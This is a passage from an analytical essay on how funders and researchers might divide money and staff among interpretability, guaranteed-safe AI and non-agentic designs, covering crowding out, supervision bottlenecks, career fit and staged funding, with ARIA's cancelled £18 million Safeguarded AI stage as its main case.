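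By the same calculation, moving from the present split to 72/12/16 would achieve about as much as hiring 45 more people and dividing them as the field does now. That gain is limited but worthwhile, since the change needs no extra money. A funder who could expand all three agendas by a fifth would achieve more that way.

Errors matter more when they change which agenda comes first for the next grant. That could easily happen with interpretability and guaranteed-safe AI, because either could come first within the range of headcounts. A funder choosing between those two should get better headcounts before refining the weights. If the order is still unclear, the funder should choose based on the quality of the particular proposals.

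## Apply the split to one grant, one team or one career

The illustrative split of 72% for interpretability, 12% for guaranteed-safe AI and 16% for non-agentic designs applies to the whole field. A researcher who copied it would spend about three and a half days a week on interpretability and split the rest between the other two, probably without getting far in either. In the same example, work on non-agentic designs needed about 85 more people, and if ten funders each paid for all 85, the field would hire 850. So anyone using the split has to ask what others are about to do, and what they themselves can do better.

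### When other funders have already given

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives expected 2026 grants for nine funders. They add up to nearly $1.8 billion, though this counts some of the money twice. A foundation's $5 million equals less than 0.3% of that total, and what the foundation should do depends heavily on where the rest goes.

Economists have studied whether government grants to a charity drive away ("crowd out") private donations. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes a study of more than 8,000 American charities in which private donations fell by about 75 cents for every dollar of government money, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. British lottery grants, by contrast, helped small charities attract more money from other sources. *Government support and charitable donations*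 (2017), a review of many such studies, found that an extra dollar of government support cut private giving by 64 cents on average in experiments but raised it by 6 cents in other data. Because the evidence is mixed, a funder should ask a group that has just won a government grant what it still can't pay for.

Large private gifts raise the same question. When Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends charities, it conceded that it would be, in part, "perfectly rational" for other donors to redirect their money. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* advises people who give thousands of dollars a year to carry on as before, and suggests that people who give millions help build other organisations that can use the next windfall.

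A group can also be short of money even though no one has judged it weak. In Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team leader says that some good groups are looking for other funders to avoid depending on one, and that others are waiting for someone to review them. Only some have plans that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. The team leader expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, so an unfilled job can leave a lot of money unspent. One commenter doubted this because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The team leader answered that finding a founder for a new project takes far more time than assessing an application. That seems right, and it means a small foundation with a knowledgeable person who has some spare time can do work that a much larger one is neglecting.

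### How fast a group can grow

Suppose a group has 40 staff, ten of whom can supervise others, and each supervisor can take on three new people a year. The group can hire only 30 people in the first year, even if it has money for 60. More money for salaries won't help until it has more supervisors. If six of the 30 recruits can supervise by the second year, it can hire 48 that year.

Supervisors seem to be the scarce resource. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can mentor others, which leads organisations to hire only people who need little supervision. MATS chose the organisations itself and summarised its impressions without counting answers. But BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on talks with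 more than ten hiring managers, also found that the managers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

Junior researchers are much easier to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published hiring evidence, projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year. That is three to four times the 604 technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the fellows should be fairly strong.

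*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) seems more encouraging to newcomers. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course on AI safety could be enough. However, they excluded technical research roles, so this doesn't contradict MATS. The hardest people to find included chiefs of staff and people with policy experience.

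None of these studies separates the three agendas, so a funder can't use them to judge whether specification writers are harder to find than interpretability researchers. They do give funders a reason to ask who will supervise the new staff whenever someone applies for a large grant.

### A foundation with $5 million

Suppose a foundation has $5 million to support non-agentic designs. It can give the money to LawZero, which has a government commitment of up to C$300 million, or to a new group with a respected founder and no staff. The figures are illustrative.

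If the governments pay the full amount over five years, LawZero will receive about US$43 million a year, and the foundation's gift would equal about six weeks of that funding. In February 2026 The Logic reported that LawZero was raising money for a team of more than 200. But at this stage it probably needs experienced people more than it needs another donor.

At $250,000 per person per year, the new group could employ eight people for two years, or 16 person-years, and have $1 million left for computing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the founder can recruit a competent team, and only a 15% chance that the same money would let LawZero do work it couldn't otherwise have done in those two years. The expected gain is then 6.4 person-years at the new group and 2.4 at LawZero, so LawZero would be the better choice only if its researchers were more than about 2.7 times as productive. They may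 well be more productive, since they have experienced colleagues and, as Riehl reports, LawZero is arranging dedicated computing with two Canadian data-centre companies, but a factor of 2.7 seems high.

The foundation should fund the new group to compare a small predictor with an ordinary language model, which eight people could do. The comparison would also provide a check on LawZero's claims. The grant is too small to build a full competitor to LawZero, because a team of 30 would spend the $5 million on salaries in eight months.

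If the founder insists on a team of 30, the foundation could offer its money as a lead gift. Fundraisers often secure about 30% of a large target from a few donors before they announce a campaign, according to NBER, because this reassures other donors that the project will go ahead. The foundation's $5 million would be 30% of about $16.7 million, enough to pay 30 people for two years and leave $1.7 million for computing. The foundation should make the pledge conditional on others providing the rest.

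Several facts would reverse the decision in LawZero's favour. If the government money were nine months late and LawZero had to stop hiring, a $5 million bridging grant could be worth far more than six weeks of funding. LawZero might also have an important project that its government agreements don't let it fund. If the founder couldn't name anyone willing to join, the 40% could easily fall below 15%.

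### Personal fit or the field's gaps?

A foundation can look for someone who suits a neglected job, but an individual has to do the job themselves. People in the field disagree about how much this difference should matter.

On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS says that the easiest way to strengthen the field is to train more "amplifiers", people who manage and support research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also argues that some people who plan to do research would achieve more by managing researchers, and that they needn't be great researchers to do so. But it warns that the field turns too many researchers into leaders, although skill at one job is weak evidence of skill at the other.

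Evidence from other sciences favours staying close to what you know. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that when researchers were one standard deviation more specialised, their papers received about 25% more citations. The benefit was smaller for more experienced researchers. Similarly, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topic less than average in their first 12 years and more than average later. This may be partly because people leave topics they are struggling with, so it doesn't prove that switching harmed their work.

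Changing direction can also be expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, used data on which scientists applied for US health grants on narrow topics to estimate that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Winning a grant moved scientists' work towards its topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. Such grants may still be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists, according to Myers (2020) in *The Elasticity of Science*. An AI researcher without a laboratory to refit can probably switch for much less than $4 million, though the change may still feel difficult. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field their most complicated career change.

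The gaps can close before someone finishes retraining. When MATS asked about hiring needs in 2024, small technical organisations most wanted "iterators", who run experiments within an existing agenda. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected "connectors", who start new kinds of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

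Neglect and personal fit both matter, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a job is worth 1.5 times as much as your present one because few people do it, but you would do it half as well, the product is 0.75, so your present job is the better choice. Neglect should be the deciding factor only when you would be about equally good at both.

### A researcher trained in formal methods

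Suppose a researcher with a doctorate in formal methods has job offers in verification and interpretability. If we take the midpoint of each agenda's headcount range, the field would gain about as much from one more typical person in either, so this researcher should choose the job that better suits their skills.

The researcher would be fully productive in verification from the start. In interpretability, they would work at 30% of that level in the first year, 70% in the second and 90% after that, though these figures are illustrative guesses. They would therefore do the equivalent of 1 full year of work in interpretability over two years, and 3.7 over five. To match verification, each unit of interpretability work would have to be twice as valuable if the deadline were two years away, and about 1.35 times as valuable if it were five.

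The verification job is the better choice if it consists mainly of writing specifications and models, because AI will probably soon write most proofs. The researcher's training should stay useful for checking what AI produces. MATS heard that senior engineers notice badly designed AI-written code that junior engineers often accept, and the same is probably true of specifications.

If the verification job were mostly routine proof-writing, interpretability would be the better choice. It would also be better if the interpretability team wanted someone to prove that circuits match the network, since the researcher could then use the same skills from the first day. A much better mentor in either job could also change the decision. Six of the ten interpretability organisations that McAleese lists had eight or fewer staff, so the researcher should find out who would have time to help.

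A trial project would improve the guesses about productivity. But people told MATS that even three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A successful trial is encouraging, and a miserable one is a fairly strong warning.

### A company safety team of 50

Safety staff at a leading AI company can study models that nobody outside can inspect. Fellows on MATS's autumn 2026 programme get $8,000 a month for computing, which pays for useful experiments on open models but not for training a large one. To put a safety method into a product, engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS reports that nobody outside the companies can study how to do this.

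Suppose a company has a safety team of 50, mostly working on interpretability, and is considering lending five people to LawZero for a year. Suppose also that access to the company's models makes each of the five twice as productive at interpretability as they would be elsewhere. Once LawZero fills the posts it already plans, one more person adds only about 1.2 times as much in non-agentic designs as in interpretability. The five should stay, because that gain is smaller than the twofold advantage they would lose by leaving.

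The team can still help with design research. Four or five people could spend the year testing outside groups' guardrails on the company's own agents, to see whether the guardrails catch harmful actions that existing monitors miss. If access doubles their productivity at this too, the work is worth 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, compared with 2 for more interpretability. The advantage is small, but other funders could also use the results to decide whether the guardrails deserve more money. The company could invite a few outside researchers to take part, which would cost it less than lending its own staff.

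One senior researcher might be worth lending anyway. If LawZero had three good recruits and nobody to supervise them, a one-year loan could add the work of four people, as long as someone else could supervise the researcher's junior colleagues at the company.

The team leader should first get a written promise that the company will keep the post open. MATS found that internal limits on headcount stopped some larger organisations from hiring even when they clearly had room to grow, so a team that lends someone out could lose the post permanently.

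The case for keeping people inside also depends on whether the company acts on what they find. If executives had ignored the team's last three serious warnings, access to the models would be worth much less than a factor of two. If that factor were below 1.2, lending the five people would be the better choice.

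## Fund exploratory work in stages and decide when to stop

In staged funding, a funder first makes a small grant for exploration, then pays for the expensive stage only if the results and the time left before the deadline justify it. For example, a foundation can pay eight people to compare a small non-agentic predictor with an ordinary language model, and wait for the results before deciding whether to pay for a large predictor.

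### What a small grant buys

*The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) compares an opportunity to invest with a financial call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Companies often follow a simpler rule and invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. Dixit and Pindyck argue that this rule fails when a company can't recover its money and could have waited, because investing now gives up the chance to learn more first. Research fits this description well, since nobody can recover the salaries of a team whose design didn't work.

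Suppose, for illustration, that exploring a design costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding something promising. Building a promising design costs $30 million and yields benefits worth $100 million, but only if it arrives before the deadline, which has probability q. The funder will build only if 100q is more than 30, so in millions of dollars

value of the exploratory grant = 0.1 × max(0, 100q – 30) – 2

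where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

| Chance of arriving in time (q) | Value of building a promising design | Value of the exploratory grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | –1 |
| 0.3 or less | 0 (don't build) | –2 |

All of the gain comes from being able to stop. If the funder had to commit the full 32 at the start, the project would lose 24 on average even if q were 0.8, because nine times out of ten there would be nothing worth building.

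At a q of 0.4, exploring from scratch is a bad investment, but building a promising design that somebody has already found is a good one. A funder with short timelines might therefore reject new exploration but still pay to develop designs from earlier work.

The formula also assumes that somebody will pay the 30. With a q of 0.8 and only a 40% chance of finding that money, the grant is worth nothing. Before it pays for exploration, a small foundation should therefore ask larger funders what result would persuade them to fund the next stage.

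### Slow designs when time is short

The case against slow designs follows from the table. A design that would come into use at the end of 2033 has a q of 0.1 if the chances of a deadline in 2028, 2031 and 2036 are 60%, 30% and 10%, and a q of only 0.3 if they are 30%, 40% and 30%. Either way, the funder would never build it, so the 2 spent on exploration would be wasted.

AI could change this by making a design faster to build. In an earlier example, faster research and engineering brought a design forward from the end of 2033 to early 2030. That would raise q to 0.4 under the shorter timelines and 0.7 under the longer ones, so the grant would be worth –1 or +2 respectively. If AI also halved the cost of building, the grant would be worth +0.5 even under the shorter timelines.

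But the same AI progress may bring the deadline closer. Suppose a design needs three years to build and two for developers to adopt, and the deadline is six years away. If AI halves both the building time and the time to the deadline, the design needs three and a half years but has only three. A funder shouldn't count on AI to get a slow design ready in time unless AI can also speed up adoption, or something other than technology, such as an international agreement, delays the deadline.

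Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, is more optimistic about slow projects in *Broad Timelines*. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its value, or a q of 0.8. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. But he wrote in March 2026, before the forecasts of late 2026, and his median date was 2038. His conclusion doesn't carry over to someone who puts a 60% chance on a deadline around 2028.

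He argues more broadly that nobody should plan around a single date, and the option calculation supports this. Suppose the funder will know much more about the deadline when exploration ends, and q is equally likely to turn out to be 0.8 or 0.1. Using only the average, 0.45, the grant would be worth –0.5. But the funder will build only if q turns out to be 0.8, so the expected value of a promising design is half of 50, or 25, and the grant is worth +0.5. Uncertainty about timelines makes an exploratory grant more valuable, provided that the funder will learn something before the large stage and is willing to act on it.

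Waiting longer can do harm, though. If the funder already had the promising design, building it now would be worth 15 on average. Waiting a year to learn which q is right would be worth 25 if the delay did no harm. If the delay cut the better q from 0.8 to 0.6, waiting would be worth only 15, the same as building now. The usual argument from options theory for delaying a large investment under uncertainty therefore gets weaker as the deadline approaches.

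A positive value also isn't enough to justify a grant, because the same $2 million might do more elsewhere. On these numbers, a funder with short timelines should turn down most slow designs. The exceptions are designs that AI could build quickly, that somebody could explore in a few months, or that would be valuable enough in a long timeline to make up for the low odds.

### Which design to explore first

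When several designs could do the same job, the best one to try first may not have the highest expected value. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) gives the example of an organisation looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to research, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and researching omega alone is worth 19.7.

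Still, starting with omega is slightly better, with an expected value of 56.3 instead of 55.9. If omega succeeds, the organisation doesn't have to pay for alpha. If it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to try omega anyway.

Weitzman shows how to rank any number of options like these. Each gets a "reservation price", the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and exploring the option. The searcher explores the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of everything left. For a project that costs c and either succeeds, with probability p and reward R, or yields nothing,

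reservation price = R – c/p

if delay doesn't matter. Suppose two safety designs each cost 2 to explore, and developers would use only one of them. A long shot has a 10% chance of a result worth 50, and a safer design has a 40% chance of a result worth 15. The safer design has the higher expected gain, 4 against 3, but its reservation price is 15 – 5 = 10, while the long shot's is 50 – 20 = 30. The long shot should go first.

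Weitzman warns that the rule leaves out deadlines, parallel research and the possibility of dropping a project halfway, all of which matter for AI safety. If the organisation in the example needed a new process within two periods, it wouldn't have time to try the two projects one after the other. Starting both at once would be worth 55.9, barely more than alpha alone. If it needed the process within one period, only alpha would be ready in time. Trying long shots first is therefore good advice if a funder expects a deadline in 2036, but not if it expects one in 2028.

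### What has to happen early

In an older essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord considers when to do work that reduces existential risk. His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that people see distant problems poorly. Early researchers may therefore work on the wrong risk, or on something others would have done anyway. He thinks specific research done too early could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

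Other kinds of work lose value if delayed. Changing direction does more good the earlier it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they happen early, and an hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it needs an early start. Ord was least sure about this reason, because business examples suggest that a couple of years' head start is usually enough. He later added Cotton-Barratt's argument that if the risk arrives early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each hour of direct work will have counted for more.

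When the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, Ord advised the field to spend the next decade mostly on setting its direction, building skills and growing, and to leave most direct research until later. That decade is over, and by late-2026 forecasts there may be only a few years left for direct research. Funders should now be reluctant to pay for recruitment that will take five years to produce researchers.

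His account of changing direction is still useful because he allows early specialist research if it shows people what to focus on. An exploratory grant does this when it spends 2 to find out where to spend 30. Similarly, a grant that produces a fair test or a reusable specification is safer than one that produces a polished version of a single design, because other projects can use the test or specification even if the design fails.

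### How ARIA dropped its £18 million stage

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the field's best-documented case of a funder stopping before a large stage. The original plan, which Dalrymple first published in February 2024, had three parts: building tools for writing and checking mathematical models, adapting frontier AI to use those tools, and trying the results in places such as power grids. Dalrymple hoped to convince the world's researchers that AI with quantitative guarantees was achievable within 15 years. He also wanted such AI to yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way, so that rival developers would have reason to adopt it together.

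ARIA planned to fund both of the later parts in stages. For the applications, it would first pay teams to find out what customers needed, then give significant funding to an estimated two to four groups. For the machine learning, it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million in April 2025. Each team would have one or two people work on a full proposal for three and a half months. ARIA said this was partly to reduce the risk of the £18 million award that would follow, and warned that it might choose nobody.

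In June 2025 ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million. One non-profit in the UK would receive all of it and work from the start of 2026 until the end of 2027. Applicants had until 1 October to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before it closed and published its explanation on 28 November, so the decision probably dates from September. According to ARIA, Dalrymple told Ammann and the agency's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

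Dalrymple expected AI companies' ordinary models to make the new team largely unnecessary. Four or five models in a row had done better than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. Ammann later gave another reason, which was that hope was fading for a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA spent the £18 million on the tools and broadened their scope from the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

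In 2026, ARIA dropped the second stage of the applications too, but considered extending a few first-stage projects that had made exceptional progress. It left the tool builders' contracts unchanged. That year, Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

The cybersecurity call of May 2026 splits the money into much smaller grants. ARIA offered each building team about £2.5–3.5 million, whereas the machine-learning plan would have put £18 million into one organisation. The period from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 allows about eight of the eight-week cycles, each ending with a chance to change course. ARIA may add money if a team reaches a clear turning point. By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the first winners. It was accepting more applications in quarterly batches and said it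 might make no awards in some of them.

### Did staging work?

Staging kept ARIA from committing £18 million to work that its own director no longer thought was worth the price. The first stage cost at most £1 million. That is a good argument for having a decision point before a large grant.

It is a weaker argument for exploratory grants, because the news that changed Dalrymple's mind came from AI companies, not from the teams that ARIA had paid to write proposals. ARIA would have learned the same thing if it had paid nobody and waited until the autumn. The £1 million did prepare ARIA for the possibility that AI would progress more slowly. In that case, ARIA would have had several carefully prepared proposals to choose from and could have started work in January 2026.

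The right to stop was also easy to overlook. ARIA had announced in April that it might fund nobody, and it even asked teams on the application form to forecast how much of their improvement would come from general AI progress. Still, Dalrymple expected to complete the selection until a colleague asked a blunt question, and a funder can't rely on that happening by chance.

Stopping caused problems that don't appear in ARIA's budget. Applicants had spent months on plans, and some had presumably lined up staff and donors. The cancellation also left a gap elsewhere in the programme, because the machine-learning organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for the new tools in May 2026 and take over maintaining their code in autumn 2027. Ammann now lists the maintenance of the tools after the programme ends as an open question. Before cancelling a stage, a funder should check which other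 projects depend on it.

Nobody can yet tell whether the decision was right. The cancelled team might have achieved something that ordinary models won't, and the developers of the tools that received the money have until the end of 2027 to show that those tools are useful. ARIA kept the money within the guaranteed-safe AI agenda, so the decision was not a judgement that the agenda had failed. This is also a single case, at an agency whose managers could change course after a couple of conversations, and a foundation whose board meets twice a year might have missed the chance.

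### Agree the rules before paying

A funder can avoid relying on luck by settling a few things with the researchers before the exploratory grant begins.

1. **Write down the result that would justify the large stage.** The test has to be one that bad designs usually fail. In the illustrative case with a q of 0.8, suppose that one in ten bad designs also passes. The funder would then build 19% of the time instead of 10%, and the value of the grant would fall from 3 to 0.3. Paying outsiders to run the test, with answers the researchers haven't seen, is probably worth the extra cost.
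2. **Measure progress against ordinary AI.** ARIA asked applicants for a baseline using off-the-shelf tools. If a team's system solves 60% of a set of problems and a general model solves 40%, the team has a lead of 20 points. If the next general model solves 58%, the lead has nearly gone, even though the team has met every target in its plan.
3. **Tie reviews to AI progress as well as to the calendar.** With METR's time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an annual review would take place after a tenfold increase. A funder could instead hold a review when public models reach about 108 hours, two doublings above the present 27. On the current trend that would be around June 2027. A fixed date, such as 1 September 2027, should serve as a backstop in case progress slows.
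4. **At each review, estimate the odds again and ignore money already spent.** Suppose that half of the 2 is gone and the chance of finding a promising design has dropped from 10% to 3%. With a q of 0.8, the remaining 1 buys an expected 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, so the work should go on, although nobody should have started it from scratch at those odds. Below 2%, it should stop.
5. **Ask one person to argue for stopping.** This should be somebody who didn't choose the project and doesn't work on it.

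The signs to look for depend on the work. These are suggestions for three exploratory projects.

| Exploratory project | Sign for expanding | Sign for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a small non-agentic predictor with an ordinary model | The predictor catches clearly more harmful actions at several sizes | Its advantage shrinks as the models grow |
| Specifying safe behaviour for a drug factory | Attackers find fewer gaps each round, and the gatekeeper still allows most useful actions | Closing each gap blocks more useful work |
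| Reverse-engineering one part of a language model | The explanation predicts behaviour in new situations, and the method works on a larger model | The work needed grows as fast as the model |

It can also be right to stop a project when none of its results are bad, and the reason for stopping should determine what happens to the money. If general AI has overtaken the work, as Dalrymple expected at ARIA, the money should go to whatever the new AI will need. If the design works but would arrive too late, the funder should consider keeping a few people on it in case the deadline moves. If the idea itself failed, the last payment is most useful if it funds a clear account of why, so that nobody funds the idea again without knowing it failed.

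### When a team disperses

Restarting a grant is easier than reassembling a team, because some of the people who leave won't come back. They also take their knowledge of which experiments failed and why the code is written the way it is.

Suppose a team has found a promising design, but q has fallen to 0.25, so building it is no longer worthwhile. Keeping the team of four for another year would cost 1. If governments then slowed AI down and q rose to 0.7, building the design would be worth 40. If the team had disbanded, rehiring might cost 3 and the delay might cut q to 0.5, so building would be worth 17 after the rehiring cost. Keeping the team is therefore worth 23 if the slowdown happens, which justifies the cost if the chance of a slowdown is above about 4%.

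The same reasoning rarely justifies keeping a team that hasn't found anything yet. With a 10% chance of a promising design, keeping the team could gain at most 4, and the chance of a slowdown would have to be at least 25% to justify that. It is usually better to let the team go but pay for two or three more months, so that its members can publish their code, tests and failed experiments and look for other jobs. The funder should set aside this money at the start, because a team that is running out of money tends to spend what is left on another attempt.
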